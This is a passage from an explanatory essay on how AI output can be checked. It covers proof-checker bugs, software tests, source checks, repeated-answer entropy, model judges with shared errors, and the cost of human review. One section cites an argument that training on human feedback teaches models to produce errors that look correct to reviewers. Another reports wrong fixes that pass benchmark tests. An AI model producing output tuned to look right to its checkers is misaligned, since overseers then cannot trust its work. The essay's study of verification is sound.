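Kernels can also have bugs. The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted the invalid proof only because of a bug, and the developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a full report. Release notes from Lean (2026) add that the bug could get past comparator too. One of the independent kernels did not share the bug, but had an unrelated one that the same proof could exploit. According to Lean, the developers fixed three more such problems in September, all found by AI testing.

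These bugs are a reason to recheck important proofs. Rechecking is possible because a proof is a fixed file that anyone can run through a repaired kernel, even after the model that wrote it is no longer available. But it can require a large computer. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of code, and refused to vouch for the work until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

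### Software

Programmers can also check code without knowing how an AI system wrote it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the inputs someone thought of. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function would pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000, but it would fail for 2100, which is not a leap year.

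Wang, Pradel and Liu measured how often incorrect fixes pass a benchmark's tests in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, asks AI systems to fix real faults in open-source software and counts a fix as successful if it passes selected tests. Of the fixes the researchers examined from three AI tools, 7.8% counted as successful despite failing other tests written by the projects' developers. Among the successful fixes, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix on some input. A difference is not always a mistake, but the researchers judged 28.6% of these divergent fixes to be certainly wrong. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a benchmark that runs the same tests would still miss them.

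Comparing a program with a trusted reference can settle much more. Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of an old video game have an ideal reference in the finished game. They compile their reconstruction with the original compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, and compare the result with the original byte by byte. If every byte matches, the two programs are identical, bugs included, so nobody has to work out how the game should behave or think of inputs to test. However, compiling discards comments and usually variable names, so a perfect match does not show that an AI system explained the code correctly.

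If the bytes differ, the programs may still behave identically, for example because a different compiler arranged the instructions differently. The programmer then has to run both on the same inputs and compare what they do. This avoids working out the expected answers by hand, but it can again miss a difference that appears only on inputs nobody tried.

For some software, programmers can replace tests with proofs. Microsoft Research has used Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, according to Lean's news page. Cryptography suits this approach because published standards define exactly what an algorithm must compute.

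### Factual text

For factual text, the nearest equivalent to a test is to look up the sources. This involves three questions, and each usually takes more work than the one before:

1. Does the source exist? A search in a library catalogue or legal database often answers this in seconds.
2. Does it say what the text attributes to it? Someone must find the passage and read it.
3. Does it support the claim? Someone must understand both the passage and the argument, and know whether other evidence changes the picture.

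Court filings show why checking that a cited source exists is not enough. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales considered two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court. In one, a claimant had used AI tools for legal research, and his solicitor had relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the point being argued. A database search would have caught the 18 nonexistent cases, but finding the other errors required reading the judgments. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources.

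In science, the third question also takes the most work to answer. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a reviewer can often get a first idea of whether a paper is new or important from its abstract, but deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusions means tracing the argument through the methods, data and unstated assumptions. Every careful reader has to repeat that work, while AI has made plausible papers easy to write.

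Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that readers could check one link at a time. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide up large Lean projects, but outside mathematics no computer can certify the links. A blueprint would make honest arguments easier to inspect but would help less with dishonest ones, because an AI system can presumably produce a plausible diagram as easily as a plausible paper.

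### What a source check costs

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effort of writing false articles with the effort of checking them. It tested each of seven AI models with each of seven methods of prompting them to produce misinformation, on 60 topics in areas such as health and finance. For every topic, the model had to invent one article and rewrite a factual one misleadingly, giving 5,880 attempts in all. Another AI model scored how checkable, harmful and credible the articles looked, and how much work they would take to verify. Separately, an AI agent searched the web to check the articles' claims and the people and organisations they named.

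| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |

The table gives average costs per article for five of the seven models. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5, had ratios of 13 and 15. The ratios vary mainly because the price of writing differs by a factor of about 33, while checking costs between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article. The ratios above 100 are therefore mostly due to the low price of the cheapest models. The checking costs are estimates. Nearly two-thirds of the average checking cost comes from web searches, which Huang and colleagues priced at 2.5 cents each, so a cheaper search service would lower every ratio.

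For one important document, 22 cents is trivial. The ratio matters to a newspaper or social media platform that receives far more articles than it can afford to check. But the 22 cents pays only for a search of public information, and checking some claims requires an expert or unpublished records. Huang and colleagues studied deliberate misinformation, so their figures may not apply to accidental errors in an ordinary AI-written report.

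Even a completed check can give false reassurance. The invented articles often combined real institutions with fictitious experts, so looking up the institution would not expose them. The misleading rewrites were even harder to detect. With one method, they scored 82.7% for how well the evidence supported their claims, only about 14 points below the factual originals. An article can mislead through what it changes or leaves out even when most of its claims are true, and comparing it with the original is the surest way to notice.

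### Outputs with no checker

Some outputs have nothing to be checked against when they are needed. If a model estimates a 30% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt within two years, nobody can check the estimate before the buyer has to decide whether to sign a contract. The eventual outcome will also provide little evidence of whether the estimate was right, because a 30% chance is compatible with either result. A long record of forecasts can show whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, but by the time that record exists, the provider may have retired the model that made the forecasts.

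In other cases, someone has destroyed the means of checking the output. Suppose a clinic uses AI to summarise a recorded consultation, then deletes the recording. According to the summary, the patient reported no chest pain. A doctor could have checked this against the recording, but can now only look for contradictions elsewhere in the notes or ask the patient, who may not remember.

Keeping more records does not settle whether a judgement is right. A model might rank one job applicant above another because she has ten years' experience and he has three. An employer can check both figures against the applicants' work histories. But if he has better references, no record will show whether her extra seven years should count for more.

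## Comparing repeated answers and using other models as judges

When an output has no proof, test or source to check it against, the variation between runs that prevents exact reproduction can help show whether the output is reliable. Suppose a lawyer asks a model ten times how much notice a lease requires. If the model gives several different notice periods, the answer is probably a guess. If all ten answers agree, the answer is not a random guess, but it may still be wrong. The lawyer could also use a different model to judge the answer.

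### Measuring the spread

The simplest way to use repeated answers is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which takes the most common answer. This is easy for numbers, but sentences must first be grouped by meaning. *Semantic entropy* does this and then measures how spread out the meanings are. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. A language model compares the answers, using its training in whether one statement follows from another, and two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. "The tenant must give sixty days' notice" and "The notice period for the tenant is 60 days" belong in the same group. "The tenant must give sixty days' notice by registered post" implies both, but neither implies it, so it starts a new group.

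If p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose seven of the ten answers say sixty days, two say thirty and one says ninety:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all fall into one group, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two agree. A majority vote returns "sixty days" for both a 7–2–1 split and a 4–3–3 split, but the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.09. The user picks a threshold, ideally by testing on questions with known answers, and treats answers whose entropy exceeds it as suspect.

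This works only if the runs can vary and the original model is still available. On a server with batch-invariant kernels and the temperature at 0, H would be 0 for every question. Ten answers from a successor model would measure the successor's uncertainty, so in practice someone has to collect the repeated answers around the time of the original run.

Long texts need a different grouping, since two full pages almost never imply each other. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time. It generates 25 fresh responses to the same prompt, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy over those three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 responses support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so a user would also need to look at the groups.

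### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose the lease says sixty days and the model answers "thirty days" all ten times. There is one group, its share is 1, and ln 1 is 0, so H = 0. Ten correct answers would get the same score. Low entropy therefore shows only that the model is consistent, although *HalluScan* says it suggests that an answer is factually grounded.

Researchers knew about this limit early on. Farquhar and colleagues brought semantic entropy to wide attention in 2024, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their method detects only a subset of hallucinations (false or unsupported output). *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, answered each question from the SQuAD reading test ten times. For about 12% of the hallucinations,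 all ten answers were identical, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

That figure counts only identical outputs, but answers can make the same mistake in different words. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured the share of hallucinations with a semantic entropy of exactly 0, meaning that the repeated answers were all grouped as having the same meaning. The share ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents, so semantic entropy would have missed almost all the hallucinations in those summaries.

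The model's token probabilities can identify some of the missed cases. On six of the seven datasets in *From Tokens to Semantics*, they typically showed more uncertainty for consistent hallucinations than for consistent correct answers. Even on those six datasets, though, 21% to 56% of the consistent hallucinations looked more certain than the median correct answer. The approach also requires a provider that returns token probabilities.

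Another response is to make the model less consistent. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* trains models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain, so that disagreement between repeated answers indicates a guess. This would conflict with the aims of an operator who wants repeatable runs.

A user who cannot retrain the model can still reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from errors that recur however the user asks. Rewording exposes only the first kind. For example, if "How much notice must the tenant give?" always returns "thirty days" but "When must the tenant tell the landlord?" returns "sixty days before leaving", the rewording reveals a mistake that ten identical requests would have missed.

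### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that evaluates an output. It receives the original question, one or more answers, usually some written criteria and sometimes source documents. It returns a score, a preference or a probability, often with a short explanation. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes several arrangements. A model can criticise and revise its own answer, or a stronger model can do the criticising. An outside judge can compare several independent answers, or models can debate before the judge decides.

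Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by how often its verdict matches a label they already have, such as a test result or an expert's opinion. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) used test results. The model MiniMax-M2.7 tried to fix each of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified three times, then picked the best of its own three attempts. A single attempt succeeded on 75.5% of the faults, and at least one of the three succeeded on 82.2%, so a judge that always picked a working fix when there was one would have gained 6.7 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.7 gained 0.4 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judging its own attempts in the same way, gained 1.7 points out of a possible 8.0.

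### When judges share their mistakes

The value of adding a second judge depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a shop has 1,000 draft replies to customers, of which 100 are wrong. A judge approves all 900 correct replies and 20 of the wrong ones, so 2.2% of the 920 approved replies are wrong.

The shop adds a second judge with the same error rate and sends only the replies that both approve. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the second misses a fifth of the 20 errors that the first missed, leaving 4 errors in 904 replies (0.4%). But if the second judge misses 17 of the 20, 17 errors remain in 917 replies (1.9%). The shop has then paid twice as much for judging to remove three errors, even though its records show that both judges approved every reply it sent.

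Measurements suggest that real models are often closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one of its datasets, which covered 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher, and reached 97% for two closely related Llama models. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more.

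When they were wrong, more accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, so choosing two of the best models does not make their errors independent. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this agreement, since two strong models marked wrong for the same answer may both be right.

A model's answers vary between runs, so comparing a single run from each of two models can misrepresent how much they overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore ran every model five times on each question and compared all 25 pairings of runs between two models. If one model gives a particular wrong answer in three runs and the other gives it in four, 12 of the 25 pairings share the mistake. The method also accounts for how readily models in general choose a question's wrong options.

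*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison favors the best model, because the researchers needed the answer key to know which one it was. At least one of the 15 models had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority did not always choose it. By comparison, if 15 voters were each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and erred independently, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

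Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation r, and those errors average out to zero, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of one forecaster's error variance:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

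If three forecasters' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.77, the average of their forecasts has about 0.85 times the error variance of a single forecast. With independent errors, it would be 0.33 times. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research and is hard to compare with 0.77 if the questions differed. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everybody makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Even so, someone who consults three models about a supplier's risk of bankruptcy should not count their agreement as three independent opinions.

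Even judges with different training can also make the same mistake because they have the same evidence. In the earlier refund example, a third model given only the false reason "damaged" would probably have approved the refund too. Giving one judge evidence that the other lacks may help more than adding another judge.

### Judging research proposals

Some judgements have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two model-written proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

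Each judge model received both proposals and the researchers' scoring guide, and estimated the probability that each proposal would win. Baig and colleagues varied the order of the proposals, whether the judge also received the question that had prompted them, and how much reasoning the model did. Accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, rising from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. Because there were so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and most of the models could not be distinguished from guessing.

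The judges' errors were partly systematic. Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, contrary to the scoring guide. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts but only 60% of all pairs, which suggests that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Running the model again would not expose such a bias, because the bias would affect each run in the same way. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

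Some models that do well on other tasks judged proposals poorly. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues rank them among the best on general tests of AI agents.

*TASTE* measures how often models agree with researchers, not how often they correctly predict which project would succeed. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about what would work and different views of what mattered. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models used little reasoning and had no web search. The published schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals, which is ten minutes each. More time might improve both the labels and the models'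 scores. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels are also human opinions, taken from conference reviewers' scores for soundness.

Models do much better when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems on which they could design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human experts with less than half the computing. *TasteVal* covers different tasks and newer models, so comparing the two benchmarks does not isolate the effect of feedback. Still, the results are consistent with trusting a model's judgment of an untested plan less than the same model's work on a problem that returns a score.

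### The price of a check

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. If the software compares every pair in both directions, ten answers require 90 comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that needs 41% fewer answers, on average, for the same performance.

Judges can be even more expensive. Ro and colleagues compared five types of check on several kinds of task and found that one check on one output could take up to 28.9 times as long as producing the output unchecked, and cost up to 53.2 times as much. These worst cases came mainly from extra model calls and long rounds of feedback. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, and redundant checks sometimes reduced it by introducing conflicting judgements.

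Where the checks go therefore matters. Ro and colleagues introduced faults into more than 100 multi-step workflows, one step at a time, by changing instructions, deleting context or replacing outputs. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, because a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Their system prioritizes checking these two steps and continues working while a check runs, going back if the check fails. This saves time when a step can be undone, but it is unsuitable for steps that can't easily be reversed, such as payments.

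Zou and colleagues varied how often a coding agent's actions were checked. At a checked step, the agent proposes three possible actions and a judge chooses one. With MiniMax-M2.7 as both agent and judge, checking every step cost 3.35 times as much as an unchecked run and left the success rate about the same, at 75.3%. Using a small trained model to select 3.4% of steps for checking raised the success rate to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost of an unchecked run. The gain of 1.7 points is not large compared with the variation between repeated trials, so the saving is better established than the improvement. The cost figure also leaves out the cost of running the small model.

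Better choices can shorten a run, so Zou and colleagues asked how much shorter it must be to offset the cost of the checks. In their example, an unchecked run costs 5 units, 4 for the text the model reads and 1 for the text it writes. If the agent proposes three actions at every step, writing costs 3 units, but reading costs only 5.6 because rereading the same text is discounted. The judge's reading and writing add 6 units. The total is 14.6, so the run would have to be 66% shorter to bring the cost back to 5 units.

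| Steps checked | Cost if the run is no shorter | Shortening needed, agent's own model as judge | Shortening needed, judge free to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10× | 9% | 3% |
| 15% | 1.29× | 22% | 10% |
| 100% | 2.92× | 66% | 42% |

Zou and colleagues observed reductions of at most 17% for one model and 19% for the other. At that rate, checking every step could not recover its cost, but checking one step in 20 might. This calculation leaves out the value of a correct result. A company might be willing to pay three times as much to avoid a dangerous fault, but in these experiments checking every step did not provide that extra reliability.

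### Why agreement needs checking too

Asking a model the same question several times is a good way to expose unstable guesses, such as an invented date that changes with every request. A different model may catch a mistake that the first one makes every time, particularly if the second model has better evidence. Neither method is likely to catch a mistake that most models make consistently. If nearly every model misreads the same clause of a lease, ten repeated answers will contain the same error, and neither a majority vote nor a panel of model judges will catch it.

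A company therefore has good reason to hold an output back when its models disagree, but only weak reason to release one because they agree. If its reviewers see only the cases on which the models disagree, they will have much less to read but will never see the errors that the models share. To find those errors, they also need to check a random sample of the answers on which every model agreed.

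## Human review: its cost, its misses and how much to check

When models make the same mistake, a person has to read the output to find it. Having a person read output costs far more than having a model write it, and people miss errors too. An organisation that uses a lot of AI output therefore has to decide which outputs people will read and how much to trust their approval.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

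This problem is acute for lawyers because they are personally responsible for what they file in court. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), the law lecturer Joshua Yuvaraj argues that any time AI saves lawyers brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value (time saved on drafting minus time spent on checking) is often negligible. He expects checking to take a lot of time because a model generates statements without establishing whether they are true, and because lawyers cannot see how it arrived at them. Lawyers therefore can't tell which parts are weak, and must check them all to meet their duty not to mislead the court.

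In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and explains why the two figures should rise together. The more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients, and the more important checking becomes. Yuvaraj also cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time, though tools have changed a lot since.

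*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that the paper has no new evidence, since nobody timed lawyers working with and without AI. It also argues that lawyers can choose their tasks, so one who finds AI useless for legal research can still use it elsewhere. It adds that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and expert witnesses, so checking is not new work. It says that editing a draft of "say 60% quality" is quicker than starting from a blank page, but it gives no timings either. A reader commented that invented cases do create new work, because a lawyer can search for a long time before concluding that a case does not exist. But a search of a legal database often settles that quickly.

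The paradox is most convincing for tasks where checking means redoing most of the work, such as writing a research memo that cites thirty judgments. It is much less convincing when a lawyer asks a model to organize her own notes, since she knows what they say and can quickly spot a mistake.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded medical consultations, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A draft therefore saves time only if the clinician would take longer to write the note. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). AI-written replies often missed clinical context, and in some cases they could add to doctors' editing work (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts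 for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026). Checking can take more time than the draft saves, as Yuvaraj predicts, but this varies by task.

A lawyer who wants to check less needs to know how often the tool fails at the task. Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, permits less checking when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that most lawyers have no such test results and no way to produce them. They must either check everything or take a risk of unknown size.

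### Why unchecked output spreads

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and on how long people must wait to see whether something worked. AI agents can therefore do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check.

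Companies still have a reason to use unverified AI work, because a company that skips the check keeps all the savings, while its customers or the public bear part of the loss when something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues call unverified use "privately rational" for this reason. They point out that the first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. They also expect expert reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, and companies are automating the junior jobs in which they do this.

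This is a theoretical model, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on verification continuing to take a lot of effort. With proof checkers, verifying some mathematics already takes little effort. Liang (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, where the model treats checking effort as proportional to the amount of output unless a machine can do the checking. In that model, better agents reduce the effort per unit of output but don't change the proportionality.

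That reduction can still be large. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 36.6% of the time. By Liang's formula, someone who wants each stretch of work to have at least an 80% chance of being error-free must check every 22 steps. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time, they can check every 223 steps. The number of checks still grows in proportion to the amount of work, but the more reliable agent needs only about a tenth as many.

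*AI Debt* (2026) describes how judges, teachers, clients and colleagues end up checking and correcting material that its producers did not verify. An organisation that measures only the time its drafters save will leave out this work.

It is hard to know how much people check AI output in private. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 US adults surveyed said they check it, for example against other online sources. But *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) found that most Reddit users who described acting on legal advice from AI did not mention checking it. People may exaggerate their checking in a survey or leave it out of a post, so neither source gives a reliable rate.

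### Review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep better records, because developers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and data on 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

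The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

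The share with no human review thus rose from 11% to 32%. If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same months, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The records cannot show whether reviewers read those changes carefully before approving them.

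The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The lost reviews may never have caught much, or the effects of losing them may show up later.

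AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no spending limit, so its figures may not be typical.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

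Automated review also creates work for people. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more changes.

### One check for many readers

Checking an output is easier to justify when many people will use it. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a UK university business school. For half of the course, the lecturer used AI to produce podcasts, study guides, and lists of questions and answers. A teaching assistant checked everything against the course documents and corrected it before release. Students saw the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

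Producing and checking each week's set took about half an hour, mostly for checking. Over five weeks that came to 2.5 hours, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students. The same work would take half a minute per student in a class of 300, whereas a lawyer's check of a brief usually serves one client.

Dang and Nguyen compared exam marks for the two halves of the course with marks from the previous year, when neither half had AI materials. The study covered 170 students. Marks in the half with the checked materials were 2.34 out of 50 higher than the comparison predicted, mainly because marks in the other half fell. Most of the gain was among weaker students. The average gain depends on a few low marks, and removing the five lowest-scoring students from the earlier year cuts it to 1.56 marks. The reduction in the share of marks below 60% is more robust.

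Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that the study does not show that checking caused the improvement, because no group received the same materials unchecked. Students may have benefited simply from having more to study, or may have moved revision time to the half with new materials. The students' comments do suggest that the label mattered. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Dang and Nguyen see a danger in that trust, because a label can keep reassuring students after the checking has become superficial.

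### How many errors reviewers catch

The value of a check depends on reviewer sensitivity, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Researchers can measure it by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with a system in which three AI agents assess videos of teaching. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They did better on larger errors, catching 55% of ratings that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

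A randomised trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how errors planted in AI suggestions affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

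Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given a set in which three of the six suggestions were flawed. Both groups were free to ignore the advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because only half of the second group's suggestions were flawed, the loss on those three was probably about twice as large. The trial does not report what share of the errors doctors caught, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

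An older experiment, which did not involve generative AI, found a stronger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and told them the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

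Reviewers sometimes do much better. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who find something wrong in most drafts probably stay alert. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to spot than mistakes, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

Errors in today's AI output are often rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% and omissions in 3.45%. Someone who reads dozens of sound summaries in a row can easily become less careful. *Flow-by-Flow* also describes a case in which a lawyer unknowingly filed invented precedents and the trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later set aside.

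AI errors may also be harder to see than human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges. The errors that remain after such training will tend to be ones that people do not notice. If so, the share of errors an experienced editor catches in colleagues' drafts would overstate the share they would catch in a model's.

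Reviewers who notice an error do not always correct it. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often disagreed with the planted errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the consequences of failed corrections in SNAP, the US food-aid programme. AI flagged suspicious cases for people to fix, and ordinary review covered the rest. When reviewers fixed 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, 24 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors, compared with 27 when reviewers fixed all of them. Flagged cases received no further review, so any errors that reviewers failed to fix remained. Estimates of a check's value should therefore define sensitivity as the share of errors that the reviewer both finds and corrects.

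### When a check pays

Suppose a company uses AI to draft contracts. Let p be the share of drafts with a serious error, s the reviewer's sensitivity, L the loss from each error that gets through, and c the cost of checking one draft. A check pays when

p × s × L > c

The dollar amounts and rates below are illustrative unless they come from a named study. If 2% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and each missed error costs $5,000, checking a draft saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60. The check is worth doing if it costs less than that, so a reviewer who costs $120 an hour can spend up to half an hour on each draft. If the reviewer catches 44% of errors, the sensitivity from *EduPanel*, the limit falls to $44.

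A second reviewer is worth less than the first, because fewer errors remain. The table assumes that each check costs $40.

| Arrangement | Checking | Expected loss from missed errors | Total per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| One reviewer | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Two reviewers who err independently | $80 | $16 | $96 |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | $80 | $40 | $120 |

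One reviewer is the cheapest arrangement here. If each missed error cost $50,000, two independent reviewers would be cheaper than one, at $240 a draft instead of $440.

These totals also help with the dispute between Yuvaraj and Slaw. Even with the best arrangement in the table, AI drafting costs $80 per contract in checking and expected losses. But people also make mistakes, as Slaw objects. If 1% of contracts written by hand contain an equally costly error, each has an expected loss of $50, so the company gains if AI saves more than $30 of drafting time per contract, rather than the $80 needed if people made no mistakes. To settle the dispute for a particular task, the company therefore needs to know the error rate of the old method as well as the time AI saves.

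The result also depends on who bears the loss. If a missed error costs the company $500 and its customers $4,500, a check is worth $60 to them together, but the company gains only if the check costs less than $6. Catalini and colleagues expect this incentive to make unverified output more common. Making the company liable for customers' losses would give it a reason to spend more on checking.

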